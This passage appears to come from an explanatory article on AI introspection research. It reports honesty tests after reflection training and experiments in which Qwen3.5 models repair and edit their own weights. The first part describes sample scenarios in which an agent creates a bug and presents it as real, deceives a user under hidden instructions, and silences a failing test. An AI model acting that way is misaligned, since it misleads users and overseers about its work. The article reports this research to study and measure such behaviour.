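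They then tested the model on two sets of situations without asking it to reflect. In the first, the agent in the transcript had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code. The model had to summarise its progress. Its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the bug was created and 1 means presenting it as real. In the second, the model had hidden instructions to mislead a user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Its score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

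Training had also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the model's internal states before it answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score on the first test rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. On the second test, a similar removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of that effect did not come from the training.

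The model never wrote a reflection during the tests, so its better behaviour could not have come from re-reading one. The unwritten concepts must have affected its answers. But the reflections it practised were about events visible in the transcript. In one training example, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function return "False", and the reflection described this as deceptive. Anyone reading the transcript could have made the same judgement. The training seems to have taught the model to bring principles to mind in such situations, which doesn't require knowledge of its own internal states.

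An internal objection doesn't always change behaviour, either. When the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose an option it disliked, "BUT" appeared strongly in its states, yet it still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

The two tests measured honesty, so they don't show whether reflection training helps a model solve problems. To find out, researchers could adapt the method by interrupting solutions at random points, asking the model whether its approach is working, and training it on the correct verdicts. If the model then solved more problems without interruptions, practice in judging its progress would have improved its silent processing. To test whether access to internal states was responsible, researchers could compare this model with one trained the same way on other models' solutions.

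### Repairing a damaged copy

Software tools can show a model parts of itself that its ordinary processing cannot reach, including its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published in November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes a Python program for reading and changing weights. The models could also run the network being edited up to 20 times, to solve problems or to read its internal states, but they could not train it.

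In one task, the researchers gave each model a copy of itself in which they had replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with strong random noise. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. The undamaged model investigated with tools that returned information about the damaged copy. The table shows the percentage of 200 new mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged copy | After the model's repair | Found the damage |
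|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.0 | 0.0 | no edit | no |
| 4B | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| 9B | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| 27B | 58.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 | yes |

The 27-billion-parameter model first read the copy's internal states. The values in these states grew sharply with depth, so it tried edits based on the idea that the problem lay in the earliest layers, but these failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median weight. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in one matrix in layer 30, and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped extreme weights, applied it to that matrix and to 19 others in early layers, and kept it after tests showed an improvement.

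The weights showed where the fault was, while the internal states had indicated the wrong place. The model also made 19 unnecessary changes, which prevented much of the possible recovery. With only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems. The repair still improved performance on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six tests with images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

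The smaller models failed in different ways. Nearly all of the 2B model's code produced errors, and the model never read a weight. The 4B model mistook an overflow in its own calculations for a fault in the network and identified the wrong layer as damaged. The 9B model's code printed the information needed to find the damage, a spread about eight times that of any similar matrix, but the model didn't comment on it.

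This is closer to examination from outside than to introspection. A working model studied a broken network and learned about it from text printed by its tools. A different model of similar ability could have read the same output. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a much stronger model edited a small one to stop it from repeating itself.

### Editing its own weights

In the other task, the models tried to improve their own undamaged weights. The 4B model withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve any problem in its own tests. The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27B model did better once Fan and colleagues added a check on unseen problems, which took place before the model decided whether to submit. In eight such sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew or abandoned the rest. Unedited, it solved 57.2% of 490 new problems.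 The three edits raised this to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, though the first gain could be due to chance.

The model made the edit that reached 61.3% by comparing its internal states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of space, then changing its last layer along the difference. The best edit was much simpler and raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of a certain type. Both edits seem to have worked mainly by helping the model finish its answers. The share that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 28.8% with the first edit and to 26.1% with the second.

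The model could identify this problem without examining its internal states. At the start of each session, it received its own graded answers, which showed that many ran out of space and that nearly all the finished ones were right. In an earlier session, it found that its states during one answer returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens, while the text of that answer repeated the same four short sentences. An edit based on those states helped with ten looping answers the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, and the model decided to withdraw it.

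Fan and colleagues did not compare these sessions with a model that saw only the text of the failures. Such a model would have had little chance of finding the corrupted matrix, so access to the weights mattered for the repair. It is unclear whether such a model would have done worse at improving the undamaged model. Researchers could rerun the sessions, letting the model edit and test weights but not read internal states. They could also have another model of similar skill do the editing. If that model's edits worked just as well, the 27B model would have gained from the tools and test results, not from examining itself.
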